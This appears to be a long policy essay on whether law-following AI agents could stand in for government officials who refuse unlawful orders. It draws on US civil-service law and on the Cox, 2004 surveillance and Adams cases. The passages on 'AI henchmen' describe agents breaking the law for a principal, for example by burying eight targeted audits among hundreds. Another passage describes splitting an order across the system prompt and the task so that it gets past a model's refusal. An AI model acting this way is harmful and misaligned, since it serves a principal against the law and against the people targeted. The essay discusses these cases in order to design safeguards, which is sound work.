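# Can law-following AI agents replace the check of officials who refuse unlawful orders?

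## What is official refusal, and what would an AI agent replace?

Official refusal is a government employee's decision not to carry out an order, whether or not the employee stays in the job afterwards. Presidents and ministers do very little of the work of government themselves. They tell appointees what they want, the appointees tell career staff, and someone further down opens the file, sends the letter or makes the arrest. If the order is unlawful, meaning that this person would have to break the law to carry it out, they can refuse, as some officials have.

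AI agents could take over part of this work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software and other tools, with limited human direction. Once an agent does the job, the official who might have refused an unlawful order is no longer involved. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore propose training government agents to refuse too, at least where an order would break constitutional or criminal law. They call such a system a law-following AI. Whether it could replace the official depends on what the official was able to do.

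### One order in two offices

Suppose an appointee on the White House staff calls a senior official at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, names eight political opponents, and tells the official to audit them all.

Section 7217 of the Internal Revenue Code covers almost exactly this phone call. It forbids the president, the vice president, their staffs and cabinet-level officers other than the attorney general from asking the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. Making the request and failing to report it carry the same maximum penalty of a $5,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. The section doesn't cover a lower appointee, such as one inside the IRS, who comes up with the eight names without prompting from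 above. It also doesn't itself forbid the IRS from carrying out the requested audit.

The official can do several things short of simply going along, and it is easy to run them together:

- Object internally. The official tells the appointee or a supervisor that the audits look illegal, and may still open them if overruled.
- Refuse in post. The eight files stay shut and the official stays at the desk.
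- Resign in protest, which means leaving openly and for a stated reason.
- Report the order to an outside body such as an inspector general or Congress. Under section 7217 this one is compulsory, though an official could report the call and open the audits anyway.

*When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026) gives two examples meant to show people overlooking the option of staying in their jobs and saying no. (This is Sean O'Keefe of Syracuse University, not the Cullen O'Keefe who writes about AI agents.) Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, quit in January 2026 after being told to stop investigating the immigration agent who killed Renée Good. At the Social Security Administration, many employees kept giving the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, access to the agency's records after a court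 had barred it, because they feared dismissal.

Now the appointee skips the phone call and types the same eight names into an AI agent with access to the IRS case system. The agent can decline, and it can object in its reply, although the appointee may be the only reader. It can't resign, because it holds no post. It can report the order only if whoever set it up gave it a channel to the inspector general and permission to use it. The duty to report in section 7217 applies to an "officer or employee" of the IRS, and an agent is neither. So on a plain reading, if the order reaches the agent without passing through a human, nobody at the IRS has a duty to report it.

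O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also use the IRS as an example. They worry about what they call AI henchmen, agents that are loyal to their principal (the person or body they act for) and willing to break the law on the principal's behalf. They point out that such agents could pick opponents for audit without leaving any record of a conscious decision, and a taxpayer suing under the First Amendment would need that kind of evidence.

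### What the law gives a civilian who refuses

New federal employees swear an oath to support and defend the Constitution and to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office". Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* argues from the second promise that an employee whose superior orders them to break the law may refuse and arguably must. That seems a fair reading, but the oath doesn't protect the salary of an employee who refuses.

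U.S. law gives federal employees some protection when they refuse unlawful orders. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 barred agencies from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking "a law". In a later committee report, the U.S. House of Representatives described this as a rejection of the older policy for federal staff, "obey first, grieve later".

Legal protection for officials who refuse to break the "law" did not always cover regulations. Timothy Rainey worked on contracts at the State Department, and his supervisor told him to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor it had fired. Rainey refused because federal procurement regulations gave him no authority to do that. According to Government Executive (2016), his supervisors then gave him a bad review and took away his contracting duties, and the court allowed this because a regulation is not a statute.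 The Justice Department, defending the outcome, noted that his other duties had stayed the same. In 2017, Congress unanimously passed the Follow the Rules Act, which extended the protection to officials who refuse to break regulations.

The current text, at section 2302(b)(9)(D) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, protects employees who refuse an order if carrying it out would mean breaking a law, rule or regulation. The agency may not respond by dismissing or transferring the employee, giving them a poor appraisal, cutting their pay or ordering them to undergo psychiatric testing, nor may it threaten to do so.

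An employee who reports wrongdoing needs only a reasonable belief that the law is being broken, meaning one that a disinterested observer with the same facts could hold. The clause on refusal has no such language and protects only refusing an order that *would* require a violation, so the refuser apparently has to be right. Courts were strict about this even before 2017. In *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense* (2009), an employee refused to answer an investigator's questions because he thought the investigation was illegal, and the court held that an "unsupported subjective belief" did not excuse him. The tax official would have to say which law the eight audits themselves would break. Section 7217 doesn't prohibit them, so the official would probably have to rely on the First Amendment.

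The protection also doesn't extend to the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, which Section 2302 excludes from its definition of an agency. Mergen is therefore an awkward example for Gotbaum and O'Keefe, since the clause they have in mind doesn't seem to cover her. (Soldiers come under a separate law, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which requires them to refuse illegal orders.) Section 2302 also excludes posts of a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" character, and the law on these posts has changed considerably in the past two years.

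In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan from his first term for a new class of career posts, now called Schedule Policy/Career. On 3 June 2026 he signed an order placing about 8,000 staff in it, nearly all of them in the top career grades below the Senior Executive Service, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They are now at-will employees, and agencies can remove them for reasons including "subversion of Presidential directives". The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that they lose the usual notice before removal and the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals. Unions had challenged the scheme in two federal courts by March 2026.

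These employees also lose the statutory right to refuse. OPM's *Policy Template*, which the government's personnel office wrote for agencies to adapt, repeats the refusal clause word for word as agency policy. Other civil servants can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates retaliation. Under the template, a reclassified employee instead has 15 business days to complain to the agency's own general counsel, whose office decides within 60 days. The agency head or the general counsel may reopen that decision, but nobody outside the agency reviews it. If the agency's leaders gave the order to open the eight audits, lawyers who work for them would decide whether refusing it was justified.

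The administration says that none of this affects anyone who refuses an illegal order. "The whistleblower protections are there," the personnel office's director, Scott Kupor, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. The administration objects to officials who block lawful policy. The White House cites career staff who would not help draft rules on sex discrimination in education. It also cites a poll, without naming the pollster, in which a plurality of senior federal employees in Washington said they would ignore a lawful order from Trump if they thought it was bad policy. Such resistance is a real problem for any elected government. Gotbaum and O'Keefe accuse the administration of undermining the agencies that hear employees' complaints, but they agree that a policy disagreement does not justify disobeying.

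Still, the protection is weaker than it was. About 8,000 people is a small share of more than two million civilian employees, and a front-line auditor probably keeps the statute's full protection. But the 8,000 include directors, deputy directors and chiefs of staff, the people an appointee would call first. The number may also grow. Akin's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) notes that the June order tells agencies to look for more posts to move, and FEDmanager's *Administration Finalizes Schedule Policy/Career Rule* puts the possible total at 50,000. There are early signs that employees are speaking up less. One reclassified employee at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in IBTimes UK's *'Now I Can't Say Anything'*, had felt free to challenge methods and interpretations until a few weeks earlier, but no longer did. In this single, anonymous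 case, the change affected even internal objection, the mildest form of dissent.

So an AI agent should be compared with officials as they are now. These officials are protected on paper but often don't know it, and those in some senior posts depend on their own agency's lawyers.

### What makes an AI agent act as it does

An official's refusal comes from the official. An agent's refusal, if there is one, comes out of several layers of work by different people.

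The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then on examples and feedback that push it towards the conduct the developer wants. A model would normally acquire a tendency to refuse politically targeted audits during this training. Some developers publish a behaviour document, which states how their models should act. The best known are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The developer may do this for a government customer, or a contractor may do it, or the agency may do it itself if it has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

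The deploying organisation then gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before any task. It also decides which databases the agent can open and which actions it can take. Finally, the agent receives the task, which here is the eight names and whatever the appointee adds about them.

In a government deployment, the developer usually controls the training, the agency or its contractor controls the system prompt and tools, and the user sets the task. The executive therefore controls the prompt, tools and task directly, and can influence the training by choosing its supplier. Schneier and Sanders (2025) warned in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* that replacing tens of thousands of human bureaucrats is a huge undertaking, while a leader could swap one AI system for another, or redirect a welfare programme to favour one group, "with a single prompt change".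 They added that the companies in charge of the models are also open to political pressure.

The point about swapping seems right to me... 

though the one about prompts is too simple. If training has given a model a firm tendency to refuse, a new system prompt does not automatically remove it, and the appointee who rewrites the prompt may get the same answer as before. How firm such tendencies are is a question for experiment. An appointee could also avoid a direct confrontation by spreading the order across layers. The system prompt might tell the agent to score returns on features that happen to pick out the eight opponents, and the task might then say only "open audits on the highest scores".

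### How far government use has gone

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the official count of federal AI uses, the Federal Agency Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory, in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Both outlets say the total more than doubled from 1,757 in 2024, but CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 2,133, which would make the growth about 70%. Agencies count 445 of the uses as high-impact because they can influence decisions that affect someone legally or materially. The Washington Examiner opinion piece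 *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) counts 114 of these at the Justice Department. The inventory misses a good deal because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in bulk.

Most of this AI use probably doesn't involve agents. The common types that Global Government Forum lists are text identification, data analytics, summarisation, predictive modelling and chatbots, which mainly read, sort and write for a person. The type of system matters more than the total because it affects whether an official can still refuse. If a model ranks tax returns by risk and an auditor decides which to open, the auditor can refuse. If a model drafts the audit notice and an official signs it, the official can refuse too. But if an agent opens the case, pulls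 the bank records and sends the notice, nobody is there to refuse at those steps. Many arrangements will fall in between. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, for example, imagine AI investigators passing evidence to AI prosecutors, with human lawyers approving the final papers. The lawyers could still refuse, but only late in the process and with only the agents' account of the case to go on.

For the agent with the eight names in front of it, the comparison with the official turns on six tests:

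- Law: who decides that opening these audits would be illegal, and with what authority?
- Facts: what does the agent do if the appointee attaches an invented tip that all eight hid income abroad?
- Reliability: how often does it refuse the orders it should refuse, and carry out the ones it should carry out?
- Replacement: what stops the appointee from switching to another model, or retraining this one?
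- Cost: an official who refuses may lose a career, and other people notice. Does anyone notice when the refuser has nothing to lose?
- Legitimacy: voters chose the president, and nobody voted for the agent or its developer. On what footing may it refuse at all?

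## How does an official's refusal restrain an executive?

When one tax official refuses, an appointee can usually ask another. If that official opens the eight audits, the first official's refusal makes no difference to the eight taxpayers.

Refusal can restrain an executive in five ways. The executive loses the labour and expertise of the official who refuses. The order takes longer to carry out. The refusal leaves a record and a witness who can describe what happened. It warns colleagues, legislators, courts and the public, who might do something about the order. And an executive who expects a refusal may never give the order.

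Three cases from the US Justice Department are a fair test of all five, because the officials who refused were senior and much of the paperwork is now public. None is an undisputed example of an unlawful order, because no court had ruled on the order beforehand and the people behind it maintained in each case that it was lawful.

The usual terms for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them complain for longer before leaving. Kellerman points out in *Follower's Choice* that people can also combine the two, as when an official resigns in protest.

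Hirschman thought complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave. But he also saw that those who care most about quality are often the first to go, and then nobody is left to complain. Dissenters who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman described how officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War became familiar dissenters, whose objections their colleagues could predict and therefore discount.

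### October 1973: the dismissal of Archibald Cox

Elliot Richardson became attorney general in May 1973, during the investigation of the Watergate burglary and the White House cover-up. To win confirmation, he promised the Senate he would appoint an independent special prosecutor and remove him only for "extraordinary improprieties". He chose Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, and wrote the promise into a department regulation.

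Cox subpoenaed tape recordings of President Nixon's conversations, and a trial court and an appeals court both ruled in Cox's favour. Nixon instead offered written summaries, which a senator would check against the tapes, and told Cox not to go to court for any more tapes. On Saturday 20 October, Cox rejected the offer at a televised press conference.

Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and resigned, citing in his letter the commitments he had made to the Senate. The White House then gave the order to William Ruckelshaus, the deputy attorney general, who also refused. Ruckelshaus wrote a letter of resignation, but the White House announced that it had fired him. That left Robert Bork, the solicitor general, in charge of the department. Bork believed the president had the right to dismiss Cox, and he signed the dismissal letter that evening.

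The refusals of the department's two most senior officials delayed Cox's dismissal by a few hours. The rest of what they achieved came from how other people reacted. Protest telegrams flooded into Washington, and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. On 23 October his lawyer told the court that the president would hand over the tapes after all. By early November Leon Jaworski was the new special prosecutor, with better protection against dismissal than Cox had. A federal trial judge ruled the same month that Bork had broken the department's regulation. Jaworski took his demand for further tapes to the Supreme Court and won in July 1974, and Nixon resigned about two weeks later.

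It is hard to say how much of this Richardson and Ruckelshaus caused. Cox already had two court rulings behind him and had just made his case on television, so his dismissal would have caused an uproar anyway. But Nixon could hardly present it as an ordinary staffing decision when an attorney general he had picked that spring had resigned rather than carry it out. The refusals delayed the dismissal by only hours, but they helped expose it to a Congress that the opposition party controlled.

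### March 2004: the surveillance programme

Almost nobody outside the government knew about the second confrontation at the time. The public account comes mainly from James Comey's 2007 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2009 report by the inspectors general of five agencies, and documents the government declassified later.

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without warrants and to collect records of phone calls and internet traffic in bulk. He had to renew the authorisation roughly every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. He reviewed the programme and could not find a legal basis for part of it.

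John Ashcroft, the attorney general, accepted this in early March 2004 and then fell seriously ill. Comey, his deputy, became acting attorney general and refused to certify the programme. On the evening of 10 March, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Comey had hurried there ahead of them. Ashcroft refused to sign and told them that Comey, not he, had the power to do so.

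Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, with Gonzales signing where the attorney general normally would. Comey drafted a letter of resignation, and FBI director Robert Mueller, Goldsmith and several others were ready to resign too. On 12 March Bush spoke privately with Comey and then with Mueller, and afterwards agreed to change the programme so that the Justice Department could support it. Later that month he ended the bulk collection of internet records, though nobody had resigned.

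This is the only case of the three in which the executive backed down, and his concession was limited. The threat stopped bulk collection of internet records for about four months. The collection resumed under a judge's oversight after the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approved it under a different law in July 2004. Warrantless interception continued throughout. The refusals revealed nothing outside a small circle at the time. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, from the *New York Times*, and heard Comey's account of the hospital visit in 2007.

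### February 2025: the case against Eric Adams

In September 2024 a grand jury indicted Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, on charges of bribery, wire fraud and soliciting illegal foreign campaign money. The judge, Dale Ho, set the trial for April 2025. Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the indictment and the trial date.

On 31 January 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, met Adams's lawyers and the Manhattan prosecutors, led by Danielle Sassoon, the interim US attorney there. On 10 February Bove ordered her in writing to drop the case. He wrote that her predecessor's publicity had tainted the prosecution and that the case was keeping Adams from helping to enforce immigration law and fight violent crime. He also wrote that the department had decided this without assessing the evidence. He wanted the charges dismissed "without prejudice", which would let the department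 bring them again.

In *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon*, sent to Attorney General Pam Bondi on 12 February, Sassoon (2025) wrote that a prosecutor may not trade leniency for political help. She added that dismissing the charges while keeping the option to refile them would threaten Adams with prosecution if his help disappointed the department. A judge has to approve such a dismissal, and Sassoon saw no good-faith argument she could make for it. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would neither meet her nor reconsider.

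Bove replied a day later. In *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III to U.S. Attorney* (2025), he accepted her resignation, put two of her prosecutors on paid leave, announced investigations of all three and moved the case to Washington. He argued that she had no authority to contest a decision made under an elected president's policy.

After moving the case, the department did not immediately find someone to file the motion. Citing press reports, Ho (2025) recounts in *United States of America v. Eric Adams* that five lawyers resigned on 13 February, including the acting head of the Public Integrity Section, which handles corruption cases, and the official who oversaw the section. The next day Bove told the section's remaining career prosecutors that they had an hour to decide who would file. One of them agreed, and the department filed the motion that evening with three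 names on it, including Bove's.

In his 2 April ruling, Ho found no evidence that the prosecutors had acted improperly, and he wrote that everything about the dismissal "smacks of a bargain". But he also wrote that "a court cannot force the Department of Justice to prosecute a defendant." If a single prosecutor drops a case for bad reasons, a judge can refuse permission and the department can assign someone else. That doesn't work when the department itself wants to drop the case. Ho therefore dismissed the charges *with* prejudice, so that nobody could use them to pressure Adams again.

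The refusals delayed the motion by a few days and did not save the prosecution. Ho did dismiss the case permanently, which removed the standing threat Sassoon had objected to, but he took care to base this on the parties' filings and not on the refusers' letters. Sassoon's letter still contributed indirectly, though it most helped Adams, whom she had wanted to convict. After it became public, his lawyers asked for a permanent dismissal, complaining that it had revealed her office's plan to indict him again. The department did not oppose the request, and Ho cited that as one of his reasons.

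### Labour and time

The three cases differ a good deal in how hard the refusers were to replace. When the executive needs only a signature, one willing person is enough. Dismissing Cox took a short letter from whoever was lawfully running the department. Dropping the Adams case took a motion of a few pages, which Bove could argue himself. He was the only government lawyer at the hearing on 19 February, and Ho noted that the other two signatories did not attend and signed nothing further in the case.

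Officials who refuse are harder to replace when the work is long and skilled. In February 2025, 21 technologists resigned together from the former US Digital Service, which the administration had turned into the home of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* reports that they wrote that they would not lend their expertise to carrying out the team's work or making it look legitimate. Finding 21 people who understand old government computer systems takes longer than finding someone else to sign a document, though it is hard to tell how much their departure slowed anything down. Bush faced the same kind of problem on a larger scale in 2004, when Gonzales could sign in Comey's place but could not run the Justice Department and the FBI if their leaders left.

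The eight audits fall somewhere in between. Almost any authorised employee can open the files in a few minutes, but pursuing the audits takes several people months of work, and any of them could refuse later.

Delay has limited value unless somebody uses the time. Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, defines bureaucratic resistance broadly, as any action or inaction inside the executive branch that hinders it from moving. Her definition covers both open refusal and "neutral friction", which slows everything a bureaucracy does, good or bad. Richardson and Ruckelshaus delayed the order by only a few hours on a Saturday night, and no court or legislator could act before Bork signed. In 2004 the officials who refused had two days between the hospital visit and the president's change of mind, and they used them to arrange resignations. Sassoon used her time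 to write down her reasons.

Friction also has a drawback, because it slows lawful orders too. Ingber gives the example of President Obama's failed effort to close the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, which internal constraints hindered. Whether that delay was good depends on one's view of the camp.

### The record and its readers

Without the Adams refusals, the public would probably have seen a brief motion and little else. Sassoon's letter described a meeting on 31 January at which, she wrote, Adams's lawyers "repeatedly urged what amounted to a quid pro quo". She also wrote that Bove rebuked a member of her team for taking notes and had the notes collected at the end of the meeting. She added that her office was ready to charge Adams with conspiring to obstruct justice by destroying evidence.

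An official who refuses an order gives only one side of the story. Bove replied that there had been no exchange, that Sassoon had earlier said so in writing, and that he had questioned the note-taking during a discussion about leaks. Adams's lawyers also denied offering a trade. But the refusal forced Bove to defend the order over eight pages, and in court he confirmed that his original memorandum was authentic.

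The department could also add to the record. It gave the court some of the prosecutors' private messages, which it said showed "troubling conduct", and Ho ordered it to file them publicly. Associated Press (2025) reported that they included a draft of Sassoon's letter with blunter passages that she later cut. Ho found no improper motive in the messages. Someone who refuses an order should probably expect a similar search of their correspondence, and some people's messages would look worse than these.

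Hagan Scotten, one of the two prosecutors whom Bove had put on leave, corrected the department's account of who had refused. In *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney*, he wrote that he had never refused the order, because Sassoon had never asked him to file the motion. He nevertheless agreed with her and resigned.

A record restrains an executive only if someone with power reads it and acts. On 14 February 2025, Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to the department's inspector general about the order, drawing on Sassoon's letter. In a separate letter, they reminded the department's staff of their duty to preserve records. Raskin and Crockett (2025), two House Democrats, wrote to Bondi in March, and Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, attached Sassoon's letter to a professional complaint against Bove. All of this happened in public within weeks.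 But Democrats were the minority in both chambers and could not open their own committee investigation. In July 2025, the Senate confirmed Bove as a federal appeals judge.

Nixon's opponents had majorities in both chambers of Congress in 1973, so they could hold hearings, issue subpoenas and start an impeachment. In 2004 the White House told a handful of congressional leaders about the legal dispute, but in a classified briefing, so they could not take it to their colleagues or the public. The officials who refused in 1973 wrote only short letters, but these had a larger effect than Sassoon's much longer explanation. Control of Congress explains that difference much better than the strength of the refusal does.

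Ingber argues that officials get much of their power to resist from laws that Congress passes and courts enforce, so she does not expect internal checks to survive if Congress and the courts fail. She also warns that too much faith in officials can make legislators and judges complacent, since they may assume that someone inside the executive will deal with the problem.

An official's colleagues are the quickest to react to a refusal. The Public Integrity resignations came within a day of Sassoon's letter and on the same day as Bove's answer to it. The one-hour deadline pushed prosecutors toward compliance. In the Reuters report that Ho cites, the prosecutor who gave in did so under pressure and to save the others. Solidarity can therefore lead officials to resign together or lead one of them to comply so that the others don't have to resign.

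A government can go ahead with a plan even after a public warning that it is unlawful. In September 2020, Boris Johnson's government prepared a bill on trade within the United Kingdom that would override part of its Brexit agreement with the European Union. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2021) recounts that a minister admitted in Parliament that the bill would break international law, and that Jonathan Jones, the government's top lawyer, resigned over it. The government introduced the bill anyway. It dropped the unlawful clauses that December, after settling the dispute with the EU, so Jones's resignation was at most one of several pressures.

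### Orders that nobody gives

Deterrence may be the most important effect of refusal and is certainly the hardest to observe. If an appointee thinks about ordering the eight audits but gives up the idea because of how the tax official might react, there is no evidence that the official had any effect.

Bush's memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), provides one piece of direct evidence. Bush recalls that when he realised in 2004 how many people were about to resign, he thought of the night Nixon dismissed Cox. He did not want to repeat that crisis, and he worried that the press would expose his surveillance programmes. The prospect of further refusals made him change his order, though this was not pure deterrence because he had already given it. Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had failed to stop Nixon, therefore probably had some influence on Bush three decades later. Memoirs are self-serving sources,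 but Bush had little reason to invent a story in which he retreats.

The threat of mass resignations worked in 2004 partly because the programme was secret, and the White House would have had to explain the resignations eight months before an election. Bove, however, had put the reasons for his order in a memorandum and was willing to defend them in open court, so he had less to fear from publicity.

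Executives can also deter refusal. Five days before the Adams order, Bondi told the department's lawyers that anyone who declined to sign a brief because of personal political views or judgments would face discipline and possibly dismissal. Bove quoted this to Sassoon when he accepted her resignation. By early March, the two prosecutors still on the Adams case were also on leave, according to a *New York Times* report that Ho mentions. Prosecutors who doubt a later order will remember what happened to these colleagues.

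### Who refuses, and who stays

Refusals like these are famous partly because they are rare. CREW counted 72 officials who had publicly resigned in protest, a tiny fraction of the federal workforce. Such counts miss people who refused quietly and stayed, and they include many who never received an unlawful order. For example, the Revolving Door Project's running list of departures has a March 2026 entry for Kate Marvel, a NASA climate scientist who resigned in protest because the agency had stopped funding her research, not to avoid carrying out an unlawful order.

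Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck tried to explain the silence in *Resignation in Protest* (1975), a study of senior American officials at odds with their own government. Most of those who left went quietly. The authors compared them with British ministers, who keep their seats in Parliament when they resign and can attack the government from there. An American cabinet member who resigns loses the platform along with the job. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) draws a blunt lesson from the book: anyone who hopes to hold high office in Washington again had better not resign in protest. (The price is also part of why others believe those who pay it.)

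More recently, researchers have studied what ordinary officials do when they think their government is weakening democracy. In February and March 2023, Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues surveyed 394 middle-ranking and senior civil servants in 27 Israeli ministries for *Career Civil Servants’ Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding*. The government was then trying to curb the Supreme Court and to replace ministries' career legal advisers with political appointees. The researchers scored how much each person saw these plans as a threat to democracy, partly by asking what their family and friends thought, because a direct question seemed too sensitive. They then asked how likely the person was to take an outside job at similar pay, and whether they expected to speak up more or less, and work more or less hard, over the next five years.

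Among people whose sense of threat was above the median, 36% strongly intended to leave, compared with 20% of the rest. In the more worried group, 17% expected to speak up at work, compared with 28% of the others, and the figures for effort were also 17% and 28%. So the people with the most reason to object were more likely to be planning to leave and less likely to be planning to object.

The researchers could not draw a random sample for this survey, so they recruited through universities, professional networks and social media, and their sample overrepresented highly educated people. The survey also measured intentions, which people can state without acting on them. Fifteen months later, 43 participants answered a follow-up. Seven of the ten who had expressed a strong wish to leave had left or looked for other work, compared with five of the 21 who had little wish to leave. This supports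 the original answers, but the follow-up group was very small. Nobody in the study faced an unlawful order, so it cannot show how many would have refused one.

Alon-Barkat and colleagues also review earlier work with similar findings. In Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, officials who saw his appointees as illegitimate outsiders tended to fall silent, both to protect themselves and because they felt that speaking was useless. During the first Trump administration, many American officials held back from opposing Trump because they were committed to political neutrality, which is normally desirable in a civil service.

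Studies of job protection have more mixed results. Goehring, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied Mississippi state employees who lost their protection against dismissal. Dismissals rose sharply. The longest-serving employees were more likely to leave, but Democrats were no more likely to leave than Republicans. Goehring also studied a 2001 reform in Florida that removed protection from more than 16,000 mid-level posts, and found little effect on departures overall. But in the month before Governor Jeb Bush took control of the education department, which was central to his plans, affected employees there were about five times as likely to leave. Neither study measures refusal, but they suggest that most officials stay after losing protection, and that those who leave may do so early, before anyone gives them an order.

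After officials resign, the response to the next order depends on who remains. Hirschman worried that the most committed leave first. The working paper *Quitting in Protest* reaches a somewhat different conclusion from a formal model, in which moderates are the most likely to quit, while officials with extreme views may stay on under a president they dislike in the hope of shaping policy later. On that account, the remaining staff are not uniformly obedient, but they are less likely to raise the sober legal objections that Comey and Sassoon made.

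Recruitment can reinforce the effect. Moynihan's *How Polarization and Democratic Backsliding Affect Public Sector Recruitment* describes Israeli studies which found that people mostly avoid working under politicians they distrust. Some wait for a change of government and others give up on public service, so vacancies go disproportionately to applicants who are comfortable with the people in charge. Rutgers University's public affairs school reports on a study of 85 countries from 1996 to 2022 in which weakening democratic institutions were associated with less hiring on merit and less impartial administration, with the largest decline early in the process. This correlation does not show which came first, but if the reported timing is right, an executive may have replaced many of the officials likely to refuse unlawful orders before giving those orders.

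## What is a law-following AI agent, and why propose it for government?

An executive who wants more compliant officials normally has to wait for current ones to leave before hiring replacements. Giving the work to AI agents would be quicker, and the agents' response to an unlawful order would depend on how they were built. In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should settle this in advance by requiring AI agents in government to refuse to break the law for anyone.

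The article is mainly about AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. No such agents existed when it was published. The authors accept that a statute would need a broader definition, because an agent that could do most of a tax auditor's job would raise much the same problems.

### Loyalty within the law

An agent is loyal, as the term is used here, if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. Law-following agents and AI henchmen are both loyal. They would behave alike on most tasks and differ only when getting what the principal wants would require breaking the law.

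A henchman would still obey most laws most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because being stopped would be far worse than arriving late. If the White House appointee gave a henchman the eight names, it might well decline to open eight audits that afternoon, because somebody would notice. It might instead open eight hundred audits that included those eight people.

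The authors explain the difference using a contrast from legal philosophy. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because it lets him predict what will happen to him. H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct, even if they don't think it morally right. A henchman acts like the bad man on its principal's behalf, while a law-following agent would act like someone who accepts the rule. The authors require only that the agent behave this way, not that it have any inner attitude towards the law.

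Earlier scholars usually imagined that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which works for speed limits but not for a ban on "unreasonable searches". Language models can read the text of the law directly. They have also become much better at legal reasoning. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. The proposal is therefore to train agents to have a general disposition to obey the law, though an agent that reasons well about the law may still break it.

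The authors want agents to follow some laws more rigorously than others. They prioritise the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and they would let an agent take some legal risk where the law is unclear. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that some government work, such as writing leaflets for national parks, probably doesn't need the requirement at all.

This core leaves out regulations, which American civil servants may also refuse to break. An agent that followed only the core might have broken the procurement rules that Timothy Rainey refused to break. The eight audits support the proposal better, because the core includes constitutional law and the agent could refuse them on First Amendment grounds.

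### Duties for something that is not a person

Telling an AI agent to follow the law is odd because existing law imposes duties on people and organisations rather than on AI systems. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare it to telling cows to follow the law. An IRS employee would therefore have to report the appointee's request, but an AI agent would not.

O'Keefe and colleagues would fill the gap by making agents "legal actors", a new category of things that have legal duties but need not have any rights. The law already does the reverse with small children, protecting them without holding them to adult duties. They justify the new category by what agents can do, arguing that although we blame the stabber and not the knife, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that someone was about to use it for murder. They acknowledge that the closest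 precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

Many laws also depend on what a person knew or intended. Auditing an opponent is legal if the return looks suspicious but probably unconstitutional if the reason is the person's politics. The authors suggest several ways to handle such laws with AI agents. A court might treat an agent as knowing whatever was in its instructions, so an agent that received the eight names with a note calling them opponents would count as knowing why it had them. Or liability might depend only on whether the agent did the forbidden thing, regardless of its mental state. That would work for false statements but badly for political audits, where the motive makes the act wrong.

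In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal, and several objected to legal actorship. Some feared that it would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. The article responds that developers and users would have their own duty to make sure their agents follow the law, in addition to the agent's duty. That works if legislators enact both duties, but if they enacted only the agent's, a department could blame a machine that nobody can punish.

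Other participants thought that giving agents duties but no rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might need someone to argue its side, a right of appeal and the usual defences. In their report of the workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this "seems correct" but maintain that agents could have far fewer rights than people do. The need for some rights does little to weaken the proposal for government, where the main aim is to stop the agent from acting unlawfully in the first place.

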